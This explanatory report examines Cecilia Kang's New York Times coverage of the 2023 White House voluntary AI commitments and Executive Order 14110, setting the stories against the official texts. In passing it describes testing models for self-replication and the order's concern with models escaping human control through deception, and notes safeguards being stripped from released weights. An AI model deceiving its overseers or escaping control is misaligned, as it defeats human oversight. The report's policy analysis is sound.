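# Cecilia Kang's reporting on the Biden White House's AI commitments and 2023 executive order

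## What did Kang report about the companies' promises of July 2023?

Cecilia Kang covers technology and regulation for The New York Times. She previously spent ten years covering technology and business at The Washington Post, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's profile, *Cecilia Kang*. She focuses on the global race to dominate AI and the technology giants' lobbying against regulation, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's biography, also titled *Cecilia Kang*. In 2023 her beat included two White House initiatives. On July 21, seven AI companies made President Biden a set of promises on safety, security and transparency, known as the voluntary commitments. On October 30, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the federal government instructions on AI.

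Voluntary commitments and executive orders differ in legal force, and neither is a statute. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise, and the promise itself carries no penalty for breaking it. An executive order is a president's written direction to executive branch agencies. It binds those agencies, but it can impose duties on private firms only where existing law already lets the government do so, and a later president can revoke it. A statute needs a vote of Congress, can bind companies directly, and lasts until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

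In mid-2023 the United States had no broad federal law on AI, and the pressure for one was new. OpenAI had released ChatGPT late the year before. *A Comparative Perspective on AI Regulation* (Benizri, Evers and colleagues, 2023), published a few days before the White House announcement, recounted that about 350 AI experts had signed a letter on May 30 calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was holding listening sessions to teach senators about AI. The administration had mostly produced guidance, including a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and a February 2023 order telling agencies to protect the public from algorithms that discriminate.

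### The stories and their bylines

The Times published its main news story on the commitments on July 21, 2023. A New York University research center, whose deputy director is quoted in the story, lists it under the headline *Pressured by Biden, A.I. Companies Agree to Guardrails on New Tools*. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran a syndicated version titled *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*. Michael Shear, Kang and David Sanger probably wrote the story, but the Star-Advertiser credited only The New York Times, so this is unconfirmed.

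A second Times piece of the same date, *In U.S., Regulating A.I. Is in Its ‘Early Days’* (2023), looked beyond the announcement. A blog reposted its opening, and OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, ran a longer extract, but neither named an author. The subject fits Kang's beat and she may well have written it, but her authorship is also unconfirmed. On September 12 the Times reported that eight more companies had signed. The Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, carried a text of that story without a byline. Nothing in it points to Kang in particular, so it is useful only as context.

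Even a confirmed byline would reveal little about Kang's own opinions, including her views on AI risk. When three reporters share a story, readers can't tell who wrote which sentences, and editors change the wording as well. Attributing the passages on Chinese hacking to Sanger because he covers national security, and the passages on Congress to Kang, would be guesswork. Quoting a critic also doesn't mean that a news reporter agrees with the critic, and a reporter can doubt that a promise will bind anyone without taking a position on how dangerous AI is. The judgments in the July stories therefore belong to the Times's reporting.

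### What the reporters made of the commitments

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their executives stood beside Biden in the White House as he announced the agreement. The reporters listed five promises:

- security testing of AI products, partly by independent experts, and sharing information about the products with governments and others working on the risks
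- watermarks or other means of letting consumers spot AI-generated material
- regular public reports on what the systems can and cannot do, including security risks and evidence of bias
- the use of advanced AI on large problems such as cancer and climate change
- research on bias, discrimination and invasion of privacy

Watermarking, in this setting, means marking AI-generated images, audio or video so that people or software can detect where they came from.

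The reporters were very skeptical of these commitments. Experts had told them that the companies' existing practices already reflected the commitments. The reporters wrote that the promises would not restrain the companies' plans and that government regulators would not enforce them. Their sharpest judgment, which they attributed to no source, was that the rules were "largely the lowest common denominator" and that every company could interpret them differently. Seven companies with different products and different levels of caution had to accept the same text, and such a text tends to require only what the least willing company will accept.

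The reporters' example was cybersecurity. The companies had promised strict protection for the data and code behind their language models, the systems that generate text. But nobody had specified what strict protection meant, and the firms "would have an interest in protecting their intellectual property anyway", as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser printed it. These are separate complaints, because a vague promise may still change what a company does, and making it precise may not require anything new. The second complaint is more damaging, but it has an answer that the reporters did not take up. A company guards its secrets only until more protection would cost it more than a theft. If a hostile government stole a powerful model, other people would bear much of the harm, so a security promise could usefully require more than self-interest does, though whether this one did depends on its wording.

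The reporters added that even careful companies are vulnerable. A week earlier, Microsoft had scrambled to counter a hack of American officials' private emails organized by the Chinese government. China had apparently stolen or otherwise obtained a key that authenticates emails, one of Microsoft's most closely guarded pieces of code. The hack shows how hard it is to keep secrets, but it has less to do with whether the commitments were vague. The story then moves rather quickly to the conclusion that the agreement was unlikely to slow the push for legislation.

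The reporters wrote that the companies made the commitments partly "to forestall, or shape, legislative and regulatory moves with self-policing" and partly to signal that they were handling the technology thoughtfully. The facts in the story fit shaping laws better than forestalling them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had been asking lawmakers to regulate the industry, and many of the companies were encouraging American rules because European ones were close. No executive in the story describes either purpose, so both are the reporters' interpretation of the companies' motives. The interpretation is plausible, and it matches the interest in lobbying that Kang's biography describes.

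The reporters also wrote about the coming executive order, though the White House had given no details of it. They expected it to address "a bigger problem", which was how to keep China and other competitors from getting the new AI programs or the components used to build them. They thought the order might provoke more opposition from industry than the commitments had.

### The official text

The White House issued two documents on July 21. One was a plain-language fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The other, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was the text of the commitments. It contains eight commitments, while the story lists five.

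| Official commitment | Treatment in the July 21 story |
|---|---|
| 1. Internal and external red-teaming | Listed as "security testing" |
| 2. Sharing information on risks with companies and governments | Listed together with testing |
| 3. Protecting unreleased model weights | Absent from the list; discussed later as cybersecurity |
| 4. Rewarding outsiders who find and report weaknesses | Absent |
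| 5. Watermarking or provenance data for audio and visual content | Listed, for AI-generated material in general |
| 6. Public reports on capabilities, limits and proper uses | Listed, "on a regular basis" |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Listed |
| 8. AI for society's greatest challenges | Listed |

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. "Security testing" is a fair short form, but it leaves out what the companies agreed to look for. They promised to give significant attention to whether a model could make biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to build, and whether it could help someone find and exploit software flaws. They also promised to examine a model's use of tools, including any ability to control physical systems, and its ability to copy itself. The reporters mentioned warnings of extinction near the top of their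 story but left out the part of the agreement that came closest to addressing them. Their complaint about vagueness is still justified. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed each commitment in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) and found no common set of tests or benchmarks, no precise standard for watermarks, and no rule on how often or in how much detail companies must report.

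The story described the watermarking commitment more broadly than the official text does. The commitment covers only audio and visual content, so a company could leave chatbot prose unmarked without breaking it. It also exempts material that people can readily tell from reality, as well as recognizable products such as the default voice of an AI assistant. The official text also has no equivalent of the story's phrase "on a regular basis" and instead ties each report to a significant new model release. The story omitted the fourth commitment, under which companies would offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who report unsafe behavior. It did mention a "bug bounty" program, but that was one Schumer wanted for Pentagon employees.

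The security commitment covers model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The story's paraphrase refers to "data and code", but the weights matter more because anyone who copies them has the model. The reporters wrote that there was "no specificity" about the protection. That is slightly overstated, because the companies promised to limit access to staff whose jobs require it, to run a program for detecting insider threats, and to store the weights in a suitably secure environment. But the standard for the insider-threat program is the protection that each company already gives its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". The standard therefore depends on each company's commercial interest, which is close to what the reporters had complained about.

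### Which models, and for how long

The July 21 story's largest omission was the limited scope of the commitments. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. All of these were already out, so the model-specific promises didn't cover them. Without this information, readers would probably have assumed that the chatbots then in use were about to get new safeguards.

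The text applies the limit to five of the eight commitments, those on red-teaming, model weights, outside reporting of flaws, watermarking and public reports. These are the most concrete commitments, and they waited for future models. The other three, on information sharing, research on societal risks and work on great challenges, applied at once, but a breach of them would be hardest to show. Biden nonetheless told his audience that the companies would implement the commitments "immediately", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), though for most of the practical promises the companies could only prepare.

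There is a case for drawing the line there, since nobody had yet seen what a model stronger than GPT-4 could do, and testing before release makes sense only for unreleased models. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, the governance researchers Ee and O'Brien considered the explicit focus on frontier models one of the notable features of the announcement. The argument is much weaker for watermarks, since people could already make convincing fake pictures with the generators of 2023. The text also has no test for "overall more powerful", and "current" is ambiguous. It could mean as of July 2023, so that the commitments cover every stronger model from then on, or as of each model's release, so that they cover only models more powerful than everything else on the market at the time.

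Specialists quickly noticed the limit on the commitments' scope. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a client advisory from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, said that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models. On July 24 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, added the scope sentence to its annotated copy of the fact sheet, which had left it out. The July 21 story follows the fact sheet closely, down to its broad wording on AI-generated content, so reporters on a same-day deadline may have worked from that shorter document. Even so, the omission weakened their argument that the companies had given up little, because the scope clause was better evidence for it than anything they printed.

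They also left out duration. The companies state only that they "intend" the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The text sets no expiry date or review schedule, and it does not explain what kind of regulation would release the companies. If Congress never acted, the promises would in principle continue indefinitely.

### Eight more signatories

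On September 12 the White House announced a second group of signatories in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The Times text in the Deccan Herald names five of them and omits Meta from its list of the July signatories. It does state that the measures "are not regulations and are not enforced by the government". It also refers to companies testing "future products", which is closer to the actual scope of the commitments than anything in the July story.

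The wording had changed by September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applied the model-specific promises to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one. This was stricter for a company behind the leaders, which under the July wording could have kept releasing models weaker than GPT-4 for years without being covered. Now its next improvement would be covered. Other edits gave companies more room. They had to examine the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and both red-teaming and information sharing became subject to privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. Some of this is sensible, since a company that makes photo-editing software has little reason to test for help with radiological weapons. But it also let each signatory decide what was relevant, the same latitude that the July reporters had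 objected to.

### The "Early Days" argument

The second Times piece of July 21 described the commitments as part of a busy season of hearings, news conferences, speeches introducing bills, and meetings with executives at the White House. According to the extract at OODA Loop, this activity was "not very meaningful yet" in setting policy. The piece said the country was at the start of a long and difficult path toward AI rules, and that it was too soon to predict "even the roughest sketches" of regulations to protect consumers or contain the risks to jobs, security and the spread of disinformation. It cited lawmakers and policy experts, including Chris Lewis, president of the consumer group Public Knowledge.

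The argument depends on treating an action as meaningful only if it moves the country toward binding rules. By that test, the evidence was strong. The companion news story reported that Congress was far from agreement and that many members still struggled to understand what AI was. The administration hardly disagreed, since its own text called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* reported that Biden said the same day that the technology would need new laws, regulations and oversight.

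The commitments look better when judged less strictly. WilmerHale acknowledged that they were broadly worded and had no enforcement mechanism, but still called them the administration's most serious step yet toward a regulatory structure for AI. Seven companies agreed in writing to test for a list of dangers and publish the results, and later rules could borrow both the list and the duty to publish. The "Early Days" piece described Congress as the main source of such rules, but the next ones came from the White House a little over three months later.

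## What did the executive order require, and how accurately did the stories describe it?

The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 tasks assigned to over 50 federal entities. *On the Executive Order*, a LessWrong forum post based on a reading of the whole text, concluded that the order "mostly demands a lot of reports", nearly all of them from within the government. The order addresses private companies mainly in section 4.2, which deals with the most powerful AI models. Kang's two stories of October 30 gave that section the most prominence.

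Sanger and Kang (2023) previewed the order in *Biden to Issue First Regulations on Artificial Intelligence Systems*, relying on what officials told them because the administration had not yet released the text. The San Juan Daily Star, a Puerto Rican newspaper, printed the article under their names. Kang and Sanger then covered the signing in *Biden Issues Executive Order to Create A.I. Safeguards*. The full text of that story circulates in a copy without a byline, Engineering Review's *US moves to regulate artificial intelligence, signs order*, which has a new headline and "last week" where the Times had "on Monday". The copy is probably faithful otherwise, because the three passages that ETCentric's *President Biden Signs Executive Order to Contain Risks of AI* (2023) quotes from the Times match it word for word. None of those passages concerns testing or cloud services, but on those points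 the copy closely resembles the preview.

### Who had to report, and what

The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the secretary of commerce to require reports from companies within 90 days, by January 28, 2024, so no company owed a report on the day Biden signed it. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president require certain actions and information from industry for national defense.

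The main duty fell on companies that were developing a dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, generally without people labeling the data, that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and works across many kinds of task. The model also had to be good, or easy to modify to become good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Models with safeguards against misuse still met the definition, which makes sense because users sometimes get around safeguards.

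These companies had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives

The red-teaming requirement had two stages. At first, companies had to give the government the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This list closely follows the one in the July commitments, without chemical and radiological weapons, but the order let the government see the results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards,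 had 270 days to write guidelines for red-team tests. After that, companies would report how their models performed in tests based on the guidelines.

The order also required anyone with a very large computing cluster (a group of linked machines that could train such a model) to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

Neither story mentions the clusters, the training plans or the model weights. The weights are the most surprising omission, because the July story had criticized the companies' promise of strict cybersecurity as lacking specifics. The order didn't supply them either, since section 4.2 required companies to describe their protections but set no minimum. But officials would at least have learned who held the most powerful models and how well those models were guarded.

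Sanger and Kang also wrote that the order affected only American companies. The text has no such limit, though the government would have struggled to get reports from a foreign developer with no business in the United States.

### The reporting thresholds

A company can't know before training whether its model will be good at helping someone build a weapon. The order therefore required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting, and it set interim conditions based on computation, counted in single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications.

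| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A model of any kind | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| A computing cluster in a single data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second |

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. The order does not explain why, but the likely reason is that specialized biology models are much smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold would not have covered them.

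The order also has no formula for estimating computation in advance, but developers commonly use a simple one: multiply 6 by the number of parameters and by the number of training tokens. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

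6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

That is 20 percent above the general threshold, so the developer would have had to report. With 16 trillion tokens, the same model would need 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold. A cluster exactly at the threshold for clusters would need about 14 days for the larger run at its theoretical maximum speed. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so it would probably take a month or more.

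The estimate also depends on a model's design. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that part. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, the estimate would drop to 1.2 × 10²⁵, far under the threshold. Computation is a rough guide to danger, because a harmless model could exceed the threshold and a model with a dangerous skill could stay below it. But a company can calculate the figure before training starts, and officials can check it against the size of the cluster and the length of the run.

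The thresholds also determined which products the order covered. A senior administration official told Axios' *AI+* (2023) that the reporting duty would apply to future models above a computing threshold and would not restrict AI tools already on the market. The order's text covers "any model that was trained" with enough computation, including existing ones, but the administration evidently thought that no existing model qualified. Sanger and Kang correctly wrote that the order was aimed at the most advanced future systems and largely left alone the chatbots that people could already use to spread disinformation.

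### Did companies have to test their models?

Both stories reported that companies had to test their most advanced systems to make sure nobody could use them to produce biological or nuclear weapons, and then report the findings. A reader would take this to mean that companies had to run the tests, their models had to pass, and the government had to see the results. Only the duty to share results is clearly in section 4.2.

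In the interim stage, the order clearly did not require testing, because companies had to report only on tests "that the company has conducted." A company that had run no tests on biological weapons had no results to report. In the later stage, companies would have to report a model's performance in "relevant" tests based on the NIST guidelines. One could reasonably argue that this required testing, since nobody can report a performance without first running the test, and this is the best defense of the reporters' wording. But the order never directly required companies to test, and NIST's task was to write guidelines that would "enable" developers to do so. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024), a section-by-section summary for the legal publication Lawfare, also described the provision as a reporting requirement.

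Section 4.2 set no safety standard that a model had to pass and did not require government approval before release. A company could have found that its model gave useful help with a biological weapon, reported the finding and any steps it had taken in response, and released the model without violating that section.

The nuclear half of the claim is also doubtful. The interim list of test subjects includes biological weapons but not nuclear ones. Nuclear weapons appear in the definition of a dual-use foundation model, and the order gave a government agency, the Energy Department, the job of developing tools to evaluate whether AI systems could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The preview also reported an Energy Department official's statement that the National Nuclear Security Administration was already exploring how AI could speed the spread of nuclear weapons, which fits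 that government role better than the preview's opening does.

The White House encouraged the stronger reading. At the signing, Biden said that the order would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used", according to the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023). He said this meant telling the government about large systems and sharing "rigorous independent test results", though section 4.2 doesn't require independent tests either. The White House's fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), described the duty more carefully, stating that companies must notify the government when training a high-risk model and share the results of all red-team safety tests. But it added that these measures would ensure that systems were safe before companies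 made them public, which reporting alone can't do.

The preview came out before Biden spoke, so his speech cannot explain its wording, but officials may have briefed the reporters in similar terms. Axios, working from the fact sheet, reported the same day that developers would have to share test results, so a more accurate description was available by that deadline.

The signing-day story is more accurate at the top than further down. Its opening sentence describes companies reporting on the risk that their systems could help countries or terrorists make weapons of mass destruction. That is close to the order's text, although the interim item on biological weapons concerns only "non-state actors". The claim about mandatory testing comes much later and is almost the same as in the preview, so the reporters may have carried it over. That passage also refers to companies "deploying" advanced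 tools. Under the order, the reporting duty begins when a company develops a model or even plans to, so officials could have learned of a model long before the public did.

Neither story mentions one measure against biological weapons that had a clearer consequence. The order required agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that follow a screening framework. Researchers who bought elsewhere would have risked losing their federal funding. Sanger and Kang did describe the general method, writing that the White House hoped to use "the power of its purse strings" to make companies meet the standards of their government customers.

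### Publication and watermarks

The signing-day story correctly noted that companies did not have to make their findings public. Under Section 4.2, the reports go to the federal government, and companies have no duty to publish them. The voluntary commitments, though unenforced, had asked for public reports on each significant new model, so they offered outsiders more on this point than the order did.

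The stories were also right that the order did not require watermarks, though "recommends", the signing-day story's word, is a little strong. The order gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on existing methods for labeling and detecting AI-generated content, and another 180 days to issue guidance based on that report. The White House budget office then had 180 more days to tell federal agencies how to label and authenticate their own official material. If everyone had used all the time allowed, the last step would have come in June 2025, five months after the order was repealed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the repeal date as January 20. The order comes closest to recommending watermarks in a different section, which asks the budget office to advise agencies on reasonable steps to label AI output.

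Biden promised more than that, saying that when people's loved ones heard their voice on the phone, "they'll know it's really you". Kang and Sanger quoted the line and remarked that he was trying to make watermarking sound useful to Americans. Their skepticism was fair, because a watermark can show that a recording came from a tool that adds watermarks, but a fraudster can choose a tool that doesn't, so a missing watermark doesn't prove that a voice is real.

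### Foreign customers of cloud services

The stories were wrong about both the timing and the scope of the reporting requirement for cloud service providers, the companies that rent out computing power over the internet. The preview said the new regulations would require these companies to tell the government about their foreign customers. The signing-day story said, in the present tense, that the order "requires that cloud service providers report foreign customers".

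Biden had in fact told the secretary of commerce to "propose regulations" within 90 days. A proposed regulation binds nobody until the agency makes it final, normally after taking public comments. By contrast, under the order the secretary "shall require" the reports from AI developers.

The planned rule was also much narrower than "foreign customers" suggests. It would have required American providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train a large AI model with capabilities that could aid malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce worked out the technical details, that meant a model that needed more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained on a cluster that met the order's threshold for clusters. A provider would have had to report a foreign developer renting such a cluster to train the trillion-parameter model above, but not a foreign retailer renting servers for its website.

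The second cloud rule, which Biden asked for within 180 days, came closer to the reporters' broad description. American providers would have to make sure their foreign resellers checked the identity of every foreign account holder and kept records of names, addresses, payments and IP addresses. But the resellers would hold these records, and the order doesn't call for routinely sending them to the government.

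President Biden's own account was no more exact about timing. In a message to Congress, reproduced in *House Document 118-75*, he wrote that these subsections "impose additional record-keeping and reporting requirements". Reporters who followed his description would have made the same mistake.

### The July forecast about China

The cloud provision was also the closest the order came to the restrictions predicted in the July story. The version printed in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser predicted new restrictions on advanced semiconductors and on the export of large language models. It said such models would be hard to control because much of the software could fit on a thumb drive.

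The administration did tighten its export controls on AI chips, but separately from the executive order and before it, on October 17, Henshall (2023) reported for Time in *What to Know About the U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports*. Nellis reported for Reuters that the changes updated the previous year's rules, which had restricted chips according to their computing power and how fast they could communicate with other chips. The new measures were meant to keep China from getting the chips it needed to develop large language models.

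The order put no limits on exporting chips or models. It required companies to report how they protected their models' weights, which might have helped officials notice poor defenses against theft. It also directed the Commerce Department to consult the public about models whose weights anyone can download, in China or elsewhere, and to send the president a report on their risks and benefits. It left wider questions about foreign adversaries to a separate National Security Memorandum, due in draft within 270 days. Sanger and Kang's October story mentioned this memorandum, much of which they expected to stay classified, and so gave a more accurate picture than the July story.

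Controls on exporting models came about 18 months after the forecast, in another set of trade rules. The New York Times' *Biden Administration Adopts Rules to Guide A.I.'s Global Spread* (2025) described them as the first controls on model weights. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they covered only proprietary models above a threshold that no existing model met, and excluded models with openly available weights. The July reporters were right about what the administration wanted to do about China, but wrong about which document would contain the controls.

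In their signing-day story, Kang and Sanger wrote that Biden acknowledged that slowing China's advances was part of his strategy, and that he "specifically referred" to the rules denying Beijing the most powerful chips. In the official transcript of the signing, Biden says his administration has acted to keep cutting-edge AI chips from undermining national security, and he never mentions China. He may have been more explicit elsewhere. The passage describes the policy accurately, but the transcript does not support its account of what he said at the ceremony.

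### The rest of the order

The stories covered the non-safety provisions briefly and mostly correctly. The preview said the National Economic Council would be among the bodies studying AI's effect on jobs, but the order assigned that report to the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, a different White House body. The preview also mentioned "potential regulations", whereas the order asked the Labor Department for best practices for employers and for options, including legislation, to help workers who lose their jobs to AI. Both the preview and the order called for guidance to landlords, federal contractors and benefits programs on preventing discrimination. The order also told agencies to speed up visas for AI specialists, as both stories indicated in general terms, and to review how they handle personal information bought from data brokers. The preview was especially careful about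 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the independent agency that polices unfair competition and consumer fraud. Sanger and Kang wrote that the White House could ask the FTC to do more but could not direct it to write rules. This matches the order, which only "encouraged" the commission to consider using its powers, whereas Dougall and Ostrowski's later summary said the order instructed it to use them.

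## How did companies and advocacy groups respond, and whom did the stories quote?

In the July 21 story, executives from three companies that had just signed the commitments welcomed them. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, called the commitments "an important first step" and a model for other governments. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said they created a foundation for keeping AI's promise ahead of its risks. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, described the announcement as part of the company's continuing work with governments and civil society. None of the three said what their company would now do differently, so the quotes are no evidence against the reporters' view that the promises mostly matched existing practice.

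Paul Barrett, deputy director of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, was the only outside critic in the version the Honolulu Star-Advertiser printed. He said the commitments were not enforceable, and that Congress should therefore pass a law requiring transparency, privacy protections and more research on the risks of generative AI.

In their preview of the executive order, Sanger and Kang quoted Lauren Kahn, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She called the order an important first step and said that "executive orders set norms". She presumably meant that an order can change what companies treat as normal practice even where it can't compel them. Federal purchasing could have this effect, for example, because a company that builds to the government's standards may find it simpler to do so for all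 its customers.

The signing-day story includes reactions from two business groups. Robert Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for large technology companies, liked the order's focus on innovation, its workforce measures and its help for smaller businesses that need computing power. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, was warier, saying that the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) "should not view this as a license to do as they please".

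The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's full statement, published with its *AI EO Timeline* (2023), was more mixed. The Chamber called the order a step toward American leadership on AI rules and welcomed the measures on skilled workers and technical standards, but complained that short, overlapping deadlines would leave too little time for outside comment. The Times quoted only the warning to the agencies, while a collection of favorable reactions that the White House (2023) published the next day included only the praise.

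### Why some executives seemed relieved

The reporters were surprised that some executives seemed "a bit relieved" at the prospect of regulation. They explained that companies were worried about liability if people abused their more powerful systems, and hoped that the government's official approval would reassure consumers.

Both hopes make commercial sense. A company sued over a misused model could point to federal testing guidelines and argue that it had taken reasonable care. But the order did little to fulfill either hope, because it gave companies no immunity from lawsuits and no official approval for their products.

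Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the Times, talked to several executives on the day of the signing and gave a different explanation. In *With Executive Order, White House Tries to Balance A.I.'s Potential and Peril*, Roose (2023) wrote that they seemed relieved that the order would not require them to get a license to train large models, withdraw current products, or disclose the size of their models and their training methods. The two accounts are compatible, but Roose's fits the order better because the order included none of those requirements. He also draws on particular conversations, while the news story attributes its reasons to "companies" in general.

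### Doubts about the commitments

Barrett's complaint about enforcement was the most common one in July. The Electronic Privacy Information Center noted in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the announcement gave no method for holding the companies to their word. James Steyer, the head of the children's media group Common Sense Media, said in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023), that many technology companies had failed to keep earlier voluntary pledges.

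White House chief of staff Jeff Zients told NPR that the administration would use "every lever that we have" to enforce the commitments, according to Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023). He did not say what those levers were, and he agreed that the country needed legislation.

Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, made a better case for starting with promises. In ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right* (2023), they argued that governments and companies can write and refine "soft law", rules without legal force, much faster than statutes. The September signatories' revised text appeared less than two months after the first, which supports their claim about speed but doesn't address Steyer's worry about whether companies would keep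 the promises.

In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Tim Fist pointed out that the seven signatories included most of the organizations with the expertise and supercomputers to build the most advanced systems, so promises from so few companies could matter a good deal. But he wanted companies to have some way to prove that they had kept their promises, especially on security, where a company can adopt a measure that is too weak.

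His colleague Paul Scharre objected to a line in the fact sheet under which companies would release model weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". He called it a "gaping hole", because a company could consider the risks and publish the weights anyway, and other people could then strip out the model's safeguards. Meta had released its Llama 2 model the week before, and an uncensored version of one variant was online within a day. This criticism is more serious than the July story's point about cybersecurity, because better security doesn't help when the company itself gives the model away.

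Others objected to who had taken part in the talks. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that corporate leaders should be part of the conversation but shouldn't lead it, because they have a financial stake in the result. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, also told NPR that established firms could shape such agreements to suit themselves while newcomers had no say. The White House replied that other companies were welcome to join, and eight did in September. That only partly answers Menaldo, since signing an agreement is different from helping to write it, and it doesn't answer Ajunwa, because the new signatories were also companies.

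### Objections that the order went too far

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, attacked the order most harshly. In NetChoice's *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, its vice president, Carl Szabo, claimed that the order would keep new companies out of the market and that it used fears about AI to expand the president's power over the economy. He also claimed that regulations already covered AI.

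The first claim rests on the argument that compliance has fixed costs, which a large firm can spread over more revenue than a small one can. That argument applies poorly to the order's main duty on private companies, the reporting requirement. The requirement was aimed at future models, and Fist had already put the cost of training a leading system at tens of millions of dollars, so a startup that crossed the threshold would be very well funded. Other trade groups thought the order would help small firms. Linda Moore, the president of TechNet, said that a pilot program to share research resources would lower the barrier to entry, according to Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023).

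On presidential power, Szabo warned that bureaucrats could shut down any AI investment at a whim. This was a large exaggeration, since Section 4.2 gave officials reports to read but no power to block a release. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was more careful, writing on social media that the administration seemed ready to turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime", as The Washington Times (2023) reported. Thierer feared much the same process that Kahn welcomed, in which standards begin as guidance and become expectations without a vote in Congress.

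In the same article, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised the emphasis on testing because "you can't manage what you can't measure". Alondra Nelson, who had earlier led the White House science office under Biden, said in the White House collection that the administration had acted within its authority. Neither defense fully answers Thierer's point about where the guidance would lead. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, raised a narrower legal complaint in its *News round-up*, calling the order's use of the Defense Production Act unprecedented.

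The Times left out a legal argument behind the Chamber's warning to the FTC and CFPB. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes rules of vast economic or political importance. Jordan Crenshaw, a senior vice president at the Chamber, said in Roll Call's *Dueling interests ask if Biden goes too far on AI* that broad FTC rules on commercial surveillance could fail this test. He also counted as many as 90 requests for public comment under the order and feared that businesses would miss some.

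The preview included a reasonable reply to the first point, quoting an earlier essay by Lina Khan, the chair of the FTC. She wrote that AI tools "are not exempt from existing rules" and that her agency would enforce the laws it already had. That should have suited NetChoice, which preferred existing law to new rules. But Crenshaw was worried about broad new rules, which are different from enforcement of old laws.

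The large companies sounded much friendlier toward the order than some of their trade groups did. In Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order*, Microsoft's Smith called the order "another critical step forward", Google said its practices would align with the order's principles, and Amazon promised to help public-sector customers carry it out. Axios reported that Amazon, Google and Meta belonged both to NetChoice and to groups that welcomed the order. Membership let these companies appear cooperative while an organization they supported fought the same policy, though it doesn't prove that they agreed with every statement the organization made. Readers of the signing-day story would not have known about these overlapping memberships.

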